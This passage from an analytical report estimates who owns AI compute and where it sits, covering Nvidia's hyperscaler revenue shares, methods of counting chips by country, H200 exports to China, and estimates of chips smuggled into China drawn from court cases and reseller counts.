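In two of these quarters, the May figure is lower than the one stated earlier, even though it includes Meta. So either Nvidia's "cloud providers" included companies other than the four in the ownership model, or Nvidia changed how it traces indirect sales. This weakens the inference from "50% without Meta" to "about 60% with Meta", on which the 2025 shares partly depend. In the May version, Hyperscale made up 55% of data-centre revenue over the year to January 2026. The five shares in the ownership model add up to 59–60%, so their total may be a few points too high.

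When Nvidia reclassified one company, the January 2026 figure changed by 13 percentage points, or $8.4 billion. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* reports that the investor Gene Munster thinks the company is SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX has begun renting out chips, which would fit the change of business model, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed that it is the company. The numbers also don't match well, since Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, while Nvidia reclassified 6% for that quarter.

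If Munster is right about the company, the estimate for xAI is probably far below the number of chips it bought. Nvidia moved $18.1 billion for the year to January 2026, which would buy more than 900,000 H100e at roughly $48,000 per Blackwell, including networking. The estimate based on xAI's data centres is 550,000. Nearly half of the $18.1 billion came in the last quarter, so many of the chips may not have been running yet.

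In the quarter to October 2026, Hyperscale brought in $60.1 billion (56%) of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If the company that Nvidia moved accounted for about $5 billion a quarter, the other hyperscalers' share over the first three quarters of the fiscal year was about 50%. Sales outside Hyperscale had nearly tripled in a year, and Nvidia's finance chief told investors in August that they would make up "roughly half" of the data-centre business (Fortune, 2026). The five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia chips may therefore have begun to fall, though their share of all AI compute may not have fallen, because it also depends on how many TPUs Google added and how many Trainiums Amazon added.

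### The chips without a named owner

Roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute, or about 3.4 million H100e, has no named owner in the ownership data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes neoclouds as the most important group of owners after the hyperscalers. There are at least dozens of them, and they may own most of the unassigned chips.

"Sovereign AI" projects overlap with this group. Nvidia uses the term for computing meant to strengthen a country's own AI industry. It said these projects provided 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, or about $29 billion, which would buy 1.5 million H100e at the same price as before. Nvidia says these customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments promote the projects, but companies usually own the chips, and many of those companies are neoclouds. Adding a sovereign total to a neocloud total would count many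 chips twice.

CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If the estimate compared chips, those 15 companies would together own less than 850,000 H100e, at most a quarter of the unassigned amount. Much of the rest would have to belong to neoclouds elsewhere, very small ones, or other kinds of companies. But the estimate may have compared revenue or used older data, so it is only weak evidence about who owns the unassigned chips.

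Other known owners include Tesla, which said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, and US national laboratories, which have bought AMD's MI300A, a chip designed mainly for scientific computing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports gaming GPU sales as a separate segment* places enterprises' own AI systems and supercomputers outside the Hyperscale category, but Nvidia doesn't report separate sales for them. The ownership data leaves out Nvidia's own inventory, which was $21 billion at the end of 2025. Nvidia's research teams appear to rent computing rather than own any large clusters.

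The unassigned chips also include most of those smuggled to China, which Epoch AI puts at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e. At the high end, smuggled chips would make up nearly half of the unassigned total, and Chinese companies would own about 13% of the world's AI compute instead of just over 5%.

### Ownership and control

Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the Abilene site. Counting the chips there as Oracle's is reasonable because Oracle decides who rents them. But while OpenAI rents them, it decides which models run on them, and Oracle can't simply give the capacity to someone else.

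Joint ventures also divide ownership. SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with outside investors, and Meta will share its planned Hyperion data centre. Listing the whole site under the technology company makes sense for tracking who runs the chips, but it would mislead readers who want to know who loses money if demand falls. Epoch AI advises against using its figures to value anyone's assets.

A company that borrows against its chips keeps control of them as long as it makes its payments. If it defaults, the lender may be able to take the chips or force a sale, so a neocloud's holdings could change hands without any new chips reaching the market. Nvidia shares some of this risk through commitments that don't make it the owner of the chips. Libnanews reports that Nvidia has conditional agreements worth up to $32 billion with companies that rent out AI computing, and Jon Peddie Research reports up to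 $105 billion of Nvidia credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio.

AI developers are also starting to buy chips themselves. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for Google's TPUv7 in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom spoke of supplying it with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per installed chip, that is roughly 600,000 TPUs, or 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic would own 10–20% of the year's TPU production, so counting every TPU as Google's would overstate Google's holdings.

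Some of the largest owners also rent computing. Microsoft rents it from neoclouds and resells some to its customers, and Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave. Even Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, rents some from SpaceX under a deal described in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026).

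## Estimating how many chips each country has

A country's AI chips can mean the chips within its borders, the chips its companies own anywhere in the world, or the chips its companies rent in other countries. If an American cloud company owns 10,000 H100e in a Malaysian data centre and rents all of them to a Chinese internet company, those chips count towards Malaysia's total under the first definition, America's under the second and China's under the third.

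| Count | Malaysia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the country's soil | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Owned by its companies | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Rented abroad by its companies | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The Malaysian government could seize the chips or cut off their power. The Chinese company can train models on them until the lease ends, when the American company decides who gets them next. All three counts are correct, but an analyst who added them up would count the same chips three times and get 30,000 H100e. A world total has to count chips either by the country they are in or by the country whose companies own them, and leave out rentals.

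*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. If Speedmatrix owned the chips, an analyst could assign them to Malaysia or Singapore, depending on whether they count subsidiaries separately from parent companies.

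Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, also ask which country the chip's designer comes from. The designer of the Johor chips is American, which is why US export rules can apply to them even though the site, the operator and the customer are all Asian.

### Why sales by country don't give a location

Chipmakers sometimes break down their revenue by the country where they bill the customer. These figures are a poor guide to where the chips end up, because the direct customer may only be assembling servers for someone else.

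For example, Nvidia could sell chips to an assembler in Taiwan, which puts them in servers for a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company then installs the servers in Malaysia for a customer in China. Nvidia's revenue would appear under Taiwan, the billing country, or under Singapore if the cloud company bought directly from Nvidia. It would not appear under Malaysia or China.

Import statistics come closer to measuring how many chips a country has, but they don't identify who uses them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Much of the new demand came from data centres that served Chinese customers.

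### Cluster lists

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.) assigns each cluster in its sample to the country where it was located. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the sample's total performance and China about 15%, but the sample covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Other authors tend to omit this qualification. For example, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) states that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025.

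A country's share of the sample equals its share of the world only if the list covers every country equally well. If $s_i$ is country $i$'s share of the sample and $c_i$ is the fraction of its capacity that the list includes, then

$$\text{world share}_i = \frac{s_i / c_i}{\sum_j s_j / c_j}$$

If the list covered China half as well as other countries, China's true share would be 30 ÷ (30 + 85), or 26%. If it covered China twice as well, the share would be 8%. Pilz and colleagues think the split between countries is broadly right, because they checked it against other data. But China's share in their data rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, and they aren't sure whether the rise was real or an artefact of low coverage.

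China's 15% share also depends on the unit, because it is based on the chips' 16-bit performance. In H100e, which is based on 8-bit performance, the working clusters on the list add up to 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. The American total would then be nearly eight times China's instead of five times, and China's share of the sample would be roughly 10%. This is probably because many of the Chinese clusters used chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, so switching to 8-bit performance doesn't raise their totals.

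### A ranking that counted 79 million H100e

The same cluster list led to a widely repeated error. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* used 746 entries from the list to rank countries by total computing power. Its top ten countries add up to 79.3 million H100e, although the whole world had only about 15 to 20 million at the time. Voronoi, a website that publishes charts, then wrote that the ten countries "collectively operate" 496 clusters with the power of 79 million H100s.

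Dividing each country's computing power by its number of chips shows that something is wrong.

| Country | H100e in the ranking | Chips in the ranking | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 million | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

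Nvidia's best chips in 2025 were worth about 2.5 H100e each, so 188,000 chips could have provided at most 470,000 H100e. The Emirates' other 22.6 million H100e must come from entries that list computing power but no number of chips. These are probably planned sites, for which a developer may have announced only the power capacity.

The power figures also suggest that the ranking includes planned clusters. It lists eight clusters in the Emirates with 6.4 GW in total, an average of 800 MW each, while the largest working cluster in the world in March 2025 needed 300 MW. The total is plausible if plans are included, since Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of regional capacity, lists an announced 5 GW project in the Emirates. It also lists an announced 3 GW project in South Korea, the same capacity that the ranking gives for that country. The ranking lists 5.1 million H100e in South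 Korea, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the country had no major publicly known AI chip site in operation.

TRG Datacenters almost certainly counted announced sites along with working ones. The list contains both, and users have to separate them. Pilz and colleagues used only 389 confirmed, working systems to calculate their growth trends. Their total for working American clusters is 850,000 H100e, about a fiftieth of the 39.7 million in the ranking.

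France and India have a believable 2.4 H100e per chip, so this test would not have revealed a problem with their totals. But France's 2.4 million H100e is almost 50 times the list's total for working clusters in the entire European Union in March 2025. Comparing the world total with chip sales would have revealed the error immediately.

The mistake also changed the countries' ranking. China came seventh, with a third of India's computing power, despite having more clusters on the list than any other country. It probably ranked so low because the list includes few large Chinese sites that are still being planned.

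### Surveys of cloud regions

Cloud companies tell customers which chips they can rent in each cloud region, a set of connected data centres in one area. Researchers can therefore survey the regions without finding the individual data centres.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu surveyed nine cloud companies that together have about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training.

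The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a similar method. According to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*, the OECD paper found that the United States and China host nearly half of the regions with advanced AI chips, yet the same two countries had about 90% of the performance in the cluster sample. Both results can be true because the OECD method counts a region with a hundred H100s the same as one with a hundred thousand.

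OECD's *AI compute* describes the current version, which automatically checks what seven companies offer in each availability zone (a subdivision of a region) and classifies the zone by its best chip. The top class includes both the A100 and the B300, although one B300 equals about eight times as many H100e as one A100. Oracle, CoreWeave and Huawei are not yet in the data, and the OECD warns that the data don't show how many chips a zone has.

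These surveys can show whether a start-up in Chile, for example, can rent training chips without sending its data abroad. They can't be used to estimate how many chips a country has, and they leave out computing that isn't for sale to the public, such as Meta's own data centres.

### Customs records and official figures

Epoch's import explorer, which relies on customs and production records, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

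The import data give the United States about 7.2 times as much compute as China, and the cluster list gives 7.7 times when measured in H100e. Most of the apparent disagreement with the cluster list's 15% for China therefore comes from the choice of 16-bit performance. The match is encouraging, although the two datasets cover different periods and both have gaps.

Customs records include chips that go to small or unannounced data centres, but imported chips can later leave the country. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Unless the export records are also accurate, Malaysia's total will include chips that have left.

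Governments could in principle count the chips in their countries, but few have tried. Malaysia said in November that 55 of its 117 approved data-centre projects were operating, so counting every approved project would overstate how many are in use. It plans to make operators report how many GPUs they import, but only those covered by US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The trade ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' customers in China. An analyst told the newspaper that a company that provides only space and power may not know who is using the chips.

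Chinese officials usually state national capacity in EFLOPS, where one EFLOPS is $10^{18}$ operations per second. This unit is ambiguous unless they also specify the number format. A million H100s, close to Epoch's estimate for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025, could appear as any of these totals:

| Number format | Peak capacity of 1 million H100s |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 EFLOPS |
| 16-bit | about 990 EFLOPS |
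| Standard 32-bit | about 67 EFLOPS |

The largest total is 30 times the smallest, so comparing an official figure with Epoch's estimate is meaningless without knowing the format. The comparison also depends on whether the official figure includes ordinary servers or capacity still under construction.

Europe 2031 calculates from Epoch's ownership data that China has about 5% of the world's AI compute measured in H100e but 11.5% measured in gigawatts, because its chips need more power for the same number of operations. The 11.5% is close to the 10% in the import data only by coincidence, as the two numbers measure different things.

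| Method | Coverage | Latest result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster list | 10–20% of world capacity | US 75%, China 15% (March 2025) | Unreported clusters |
| Cloud-region survey | Nine companies, about 70% of the public cloud market | AI chips in 132 regions and 33 countries | Number of chips |
| Customs and production records | Compute added since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10% | Unrecorded movements and remote users |
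| Malaysian official figures | Approved data-centre projects | 55 of 117 operating | Number of chips and their users |

### Legal exports to China

Until recently, most of the Nvidia chips China could legally import were reduced-performance models. The roughly one million H20s Nvidia shipped in 2024 amounted to only about 145,000 H100e. Each H200 counts as a full H100e, so large legal shipments of it would raise China's total quickly.

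In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to allow H200 sales to China, and in January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. One of the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) limits shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity that goes to American customers for use in the United States.

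Chip counts depend heavily on the stage at which they are taken. The first row below comes from Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), and the others come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | nearly 900,000 |
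| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200 purchases that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that several large internet companies have obtained | about 10,000 each |

Treating American approvals as deliveries would overstate the number of H200s in mainland China, probably by a factor of about ten. Companies also need permission from the Chinese government, which wants them to use Chinese chips where they can.

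The chips stockpiled in Hong Kong are hard to classify. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Counting it that way would add 600,000 H100e to the chips on Chinese soil, more than half of what Epoch estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But hardly any of these chips can be running. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power for them. They should be counted separately from the chips in service, as chips that China might soon have.

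Many of the 600,000 H200s may not have appeared in Nvidia's sales. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts Nvidia's revenue from licensed Hopper chips in China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to October 2026. At $25,000 each, that would pay for fewer than 100,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $15 billion. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, so the 600,000 may include some of those chips.

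On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia hasn't said whether the halt is permanent. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that Jensen Huang, who has lobbied for these sales, has since returned as chief executive. Shipments could therefore resume, but as of early December the H200 had added little to China's working compute.

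Weaker chips may add more to China's total. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders are worth over $35 billion, or almost $12,000 per card. These are orders rather than deliveries, and datasets that count only the main data-centre chips could miss the cards.

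### Adding up China's compute

Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips to those that Chinese companies bought through official channels gives about 1.3 to 2.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch thinks most of the officially bought chips are in China.

Rented chips come on top of this. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI compute. If $r$ is the rented share of all the compute that Chinese companies use, then

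$$\text{rented abroad} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \text{compute in China}$$

If $r$ is 24%, Chinese companies would rent about 0.32 H100e abroad for every H100e in China. If $r$ is about a fifth, as ChinaTalk estimates, they would rent about 0.25.

| Part of China's compute | H100e | On Chinese soil |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | just over 1 million | Mostly |
| Smuggled chips | 300,000 to 1.6 million | Yes |
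| Chips rented abroad | roughly 300,000 to 800,000 | No |

On these numbers, China had 6–13% of the world's 20 million H100e in the country, while its companies could use 8–17%. The rental row is the roughest because it applies a share from late 2026 to the stock at the end of 2025, and assumes that IFP and ChinaTalk count the same chips as Epoch. The stock has also grown since then. Huawei's expected production for 2026 alone would add 880,000 H100e, though not all of those chips will be running by the end of the year.

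Estimates can easily mix counts by owner with counts by location. Europe 2031 takes China's share from data on who owns chips and Europe's share from a list of data centres in Europe, then assigns most of the remainder to the United States. A Chinese-owned site in Norway could therefore count towards both China's share and Europe's, while an American-owned site there counts only as European. The error is small as long as Chinese companies keep most of their chips in China.

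### How long the rented chips will count

Renting became popular because American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but did not clearly stop them from using those chips remotely. A rule from October 2023 barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review notes that the rule didn't specify whether this included chips for a data centre that rented computing power to such a company. The Commerce Department now says the rule always covered those chips.

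Before the November 2026 rule, IFP expected nearly a third of China's advanced compute to come from overseas rentals by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times. That forecast now looks too high because the rule gives data centres with large Chinese customers until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers.

Some rentals will remain legal. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Smaller rentals don't need a licence either, although National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share computing resources or workloads must add their capacity together.

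If a Malaysian data centre replaces a Chinese customer with an American one, the chips stay in Malaysia under the same owner. China's rented total falls and America's rises, but customs records and ownership data would not change. Mint suggests that American companies may take over some of this capacity, but also that the crackdown could set off a rush to smuggle the chips into China. China's rented total would then fall while the number of chips in China rose, and Malaysia's import records would still include the smuggled chips.

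## Estimating how many chips were smuggled into China

A smuggled chip is usually sold legally at first. Nvidia records the revenue, a company in Singapore or Malaysia receives the chip, and someone then sends it to China without the licence that American law requires. Analysts call this diversion.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI compute. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't count as smuggled.

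The estimate uses two methods to count the same chips. The diversion method starts from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, and the resale method starts from sellers who offer restricted chips inside China. Almost every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, if a shell company handing chips to its parent counts as a sale, so the two totals should roughly agree.

### Adding up the known cases

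Epoch AI lists twelve cases of alleged diversion, drawn from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case (141,000) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up nearly 90% of this. The other ten total about 30,000 and range from 10,000 chips to a college student's six A100s.

American prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and that brokers sent many of them on to China. The indictment doesn't name the servers' manufacturer, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Epoch AI estimates that the money bought about 80,000 chips, at $31,000 each, and assumes that half were B200s. This assumption matters a lot, because 80,000 chips would be 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) if they were all H100s and 200,000 if they were all B200s.

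The indictment gives a dollar value for deliveries to China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there. That is about 29,000 H100e at the same price and mix. But the indictment also alleges that "most of the servers" the company ordered for the defendants went to China, so Epoch AI models the diverted amount as $1.25–2.5 billion.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI believes the remaining 50,000 were mostly Blackwells. These may not have been smuggled, since new chips can sit in storage for months before being installed, and Megaspeed might have sold some legally to another data centre. The model therefore allows for anything from none to all of the 50,000 having reached China.

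A site inspection can also overcount chips. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say brokers set up thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in a warehouse before a Commerce Department inspection, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. They allegedly used a hair dryer to transfer the serial-number stickers.

To get from the cases to a total, the diversion side makes three adjustments:

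$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{alleged chips likely to have reached China} \times \text{accuracy of the reports}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

We can make a rough version of the estimate by counting Supermicro at 75% (the middle of the modelled range), Megaspeed at half and everything else in full. We use 80% for the accuracy of the reports and 25% for detection, which are close to the medians in the model.

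$$\frac{(0.75 \times 141{,}000 + 0.5 \times 111{,}000 + 30{,}000) \times 0.8}{0.25} \approx 610{,}000$$

The full diversion model has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. With the rough version's values for accuracy and detection, a total of 530,000 would require about 166,000 H100e from the cases, compared with the 191,000 used in that version, so the full model probably gives somewhat less weight to Megaspeed's missing chips.

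### How much smuggling goes undetected

The next table shows the effect of changing one input of the rough calculation at a time. The values for the first three inputs and the last are the ends of their ranges in Epoch AI's model.

| Input | Range | Resulting total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers that reached China | 50–100% | 500,000 to 725,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | 0–100% | 430,000 to 790,000 |
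| Accuracy of the reports | 61–94% | 470,000 to 720,000 |
| Share of smuggling detected | 60–10% | 255,000 to 1.53 million |

The assumed detection rate changes the estimated total by a factor of six, and nobody has measured that rate for AI chips. Assuming that Megaspeed smuggled all of its missing chips, rather than none, changes the total by less than a factor of two.

Epoch AI based its median estimate of the share of chip smuggling that is detected on detection rates for other crimes. About 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected, and Epoch considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also leaves financial records. Detecting a shipment is also easier than intercepting it. If police catch a smuggler after ten successful shipments, they can often trace all ten, which then count as detected even though the chips arrived.

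This is a sensible argument for a rate above that of drug seizures, but it doesn't justify choosing 25% over 15% or 50%. A rate of 25% means that undetected smuggling is three times the known volume. Two cases account for almost all of that known volume, so the undetected part would have to include several more schemes of that size or a very large number of small ones. Several large schemes might well have escaped notice, because the Supermicro operation allegedly ran for more than two years before the indictment. Some investigations are probably also still secret.

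The report also gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text has 10–80% with a median of 25%, while a note has 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The note is more likely to match the model. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, which the report uses for several other inputs, its median is the geometric mean of the two ends:

$$\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.60} = 24.5\% \qquad \sqrt{0.10 \times 0.80} = 28.3\%$$

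The choice of detection rate affects only the low end of the total. In the rough calculation, a rate of 80% gives 190,000 H100e instead of 255,000.

Both of these totals are smaller than the 282,000 H100e in the allegations, because some allegations may be false or the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, which seems slightly too confident because its 90% interval starts at 290,000. If the diversion model's results are roughly lognormal, that model alone gives a nearly one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000.

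### Counting the sellers

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported finding more than 70 distributors, and a month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

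Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting, with each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The volumes and the 2024 seller count come from the model behind *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

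These ranges are so wide that the central estimate is hard to define. If both inputs are lognormal, the median for 2024 is about 75 sellers, and the median seller sells about 1,560 chips, which gives a total of about 118,000. But a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700 chips per seller, which gives about 203,000. The lower total is the better guide if all sellers' volumes rise and fall together, and the higher total is better if they vary independently. The model assumes a mix of the two.

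Some buyers also arrange their own smuggling, without using a seller whom reporters could find. Epoch AI estimates that visible sellers handle about 82% of the chips, with an interval of 57–96%. Dividing the two figures above by 0.82 gives about 144,000 and 250,000 chips for 2024.

Demand rose sharply between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, the Nvidia chip designed for China. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in those months, including nearly $400 million sold by one company, Gate of the Era. The model therefore allows for much larger sellers during this period, at rates of up to about 40,000 chips a year. Nvidia told the newspaper it had no evidence of any diversion, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

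For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Even with a longer list of sellers, it could count a chip twice if it passes through two brokers, or include chips that sellers advertise but don't have. CNAS found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. That stock also can't be compared directly with a year's sales, since sellers may replace their stock several times during the year.

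### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI repeatedly draws a value from each side and takes a weighted average. It gives the diversion side more weight because court documents contain specific quantities. A weighted average of the two medians would therefore be below 615,000. The combined median is higher, at 660,000, because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and a very high draw from either side alone raises the average.

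Averaging the diversion and resale estimates also narrows the interval. The top of the combined interval is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale. This narrowing would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent, because they would often offset each other, but they are partly independent at best. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* saw on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The true interval is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

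Two earlier estimates had lower medians. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and projected smuggling in 2025.

| Period | Source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
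| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Each estimate's median is well inside the other two estimates' intervals, but the three aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and the resale side of Epoch's estimate uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their volumes. All three also rely on many of the same news stories, such as one about a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. If those stories are misleading about the market, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

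CNAS structures its model differently, with two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers, and in the other, cloud companies that are partly fronts buy large quantities and pass on a portion. IAPS's earlier report, *AI chip smuggling into China*, also modelled cloud companies as fronts. The second route closely resembles what investigators now suspect Megaspeed of doing.

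Over the two years combined, Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the others in chips and 47% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. Newer evidence favours Epoch's assumption, since the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* both describe B200s going to China in the spring of 2025.

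Epoch estimated quarterly smuggling for 2024 by splitting its annual total in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier, which puts about 18% of the chips in the first quarter and 33% in the last. The rise over the year therefore comes from the production figures rather than from observed smuggling.

### What the courts have established

As of early December 2026, one of the smaller smuggling cases had the firmest numbers. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Texas shell company called Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million of H100s and H200s, as KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports. Prosecutors said they had prevented about $100 million of chips from leaving the country. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal. At about $34,000 each, these would have cost $60 million, which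 matches the value left after subtracting the blocked exports. An estimate based on the full $160 million would be more than two and a half times as high.

The Supermicro case is only partly resolved. The Justice Department unsealed its indictment of three men on 19 March 2026 (FDD, 2026). One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on 2 November. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

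Sun's plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish that $2.5 billion worth of servers, or even $1.25 billion, reached China. The largest entry in the estimate therefore still depends on an allegation.

Less is certain about Megaspeed. Suspicions about the company became public in October 2025, when the *New York Times* reported that it had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces Megaspeed to an offshore unit that a Chinese gaming and cloud business set up in 2023. On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to its trade blacklist, according to Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia*. A listing reflects official concern about diversion and doesn't require a trial. Megaspeed has denied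 breaking the law, and Alibaba disputes the accusations against Apex.

In November The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Megaspeed was known to have imported only 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, so if the figure is right, either other companies bought many of the chips or Megaspeed imported far more than anyone had found. The chips in the alleged shipments were H100s, H200s and some A100s, while Epoch thinks that Megaspeed's missing chips were mostly Blackwells, so the two allegations may be largely about different chips.

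If the 240,000 reached China before 2026, they were part of the undetected smuggling already included in Epoch's estimate, so adding them to the list of cases and dividing by 25% again would be a mistake. If the true total was 660,000, finding them would raise the detected share from 25% to roughly 60%. The total could also have been higher than Epoch thought, and the allegation alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

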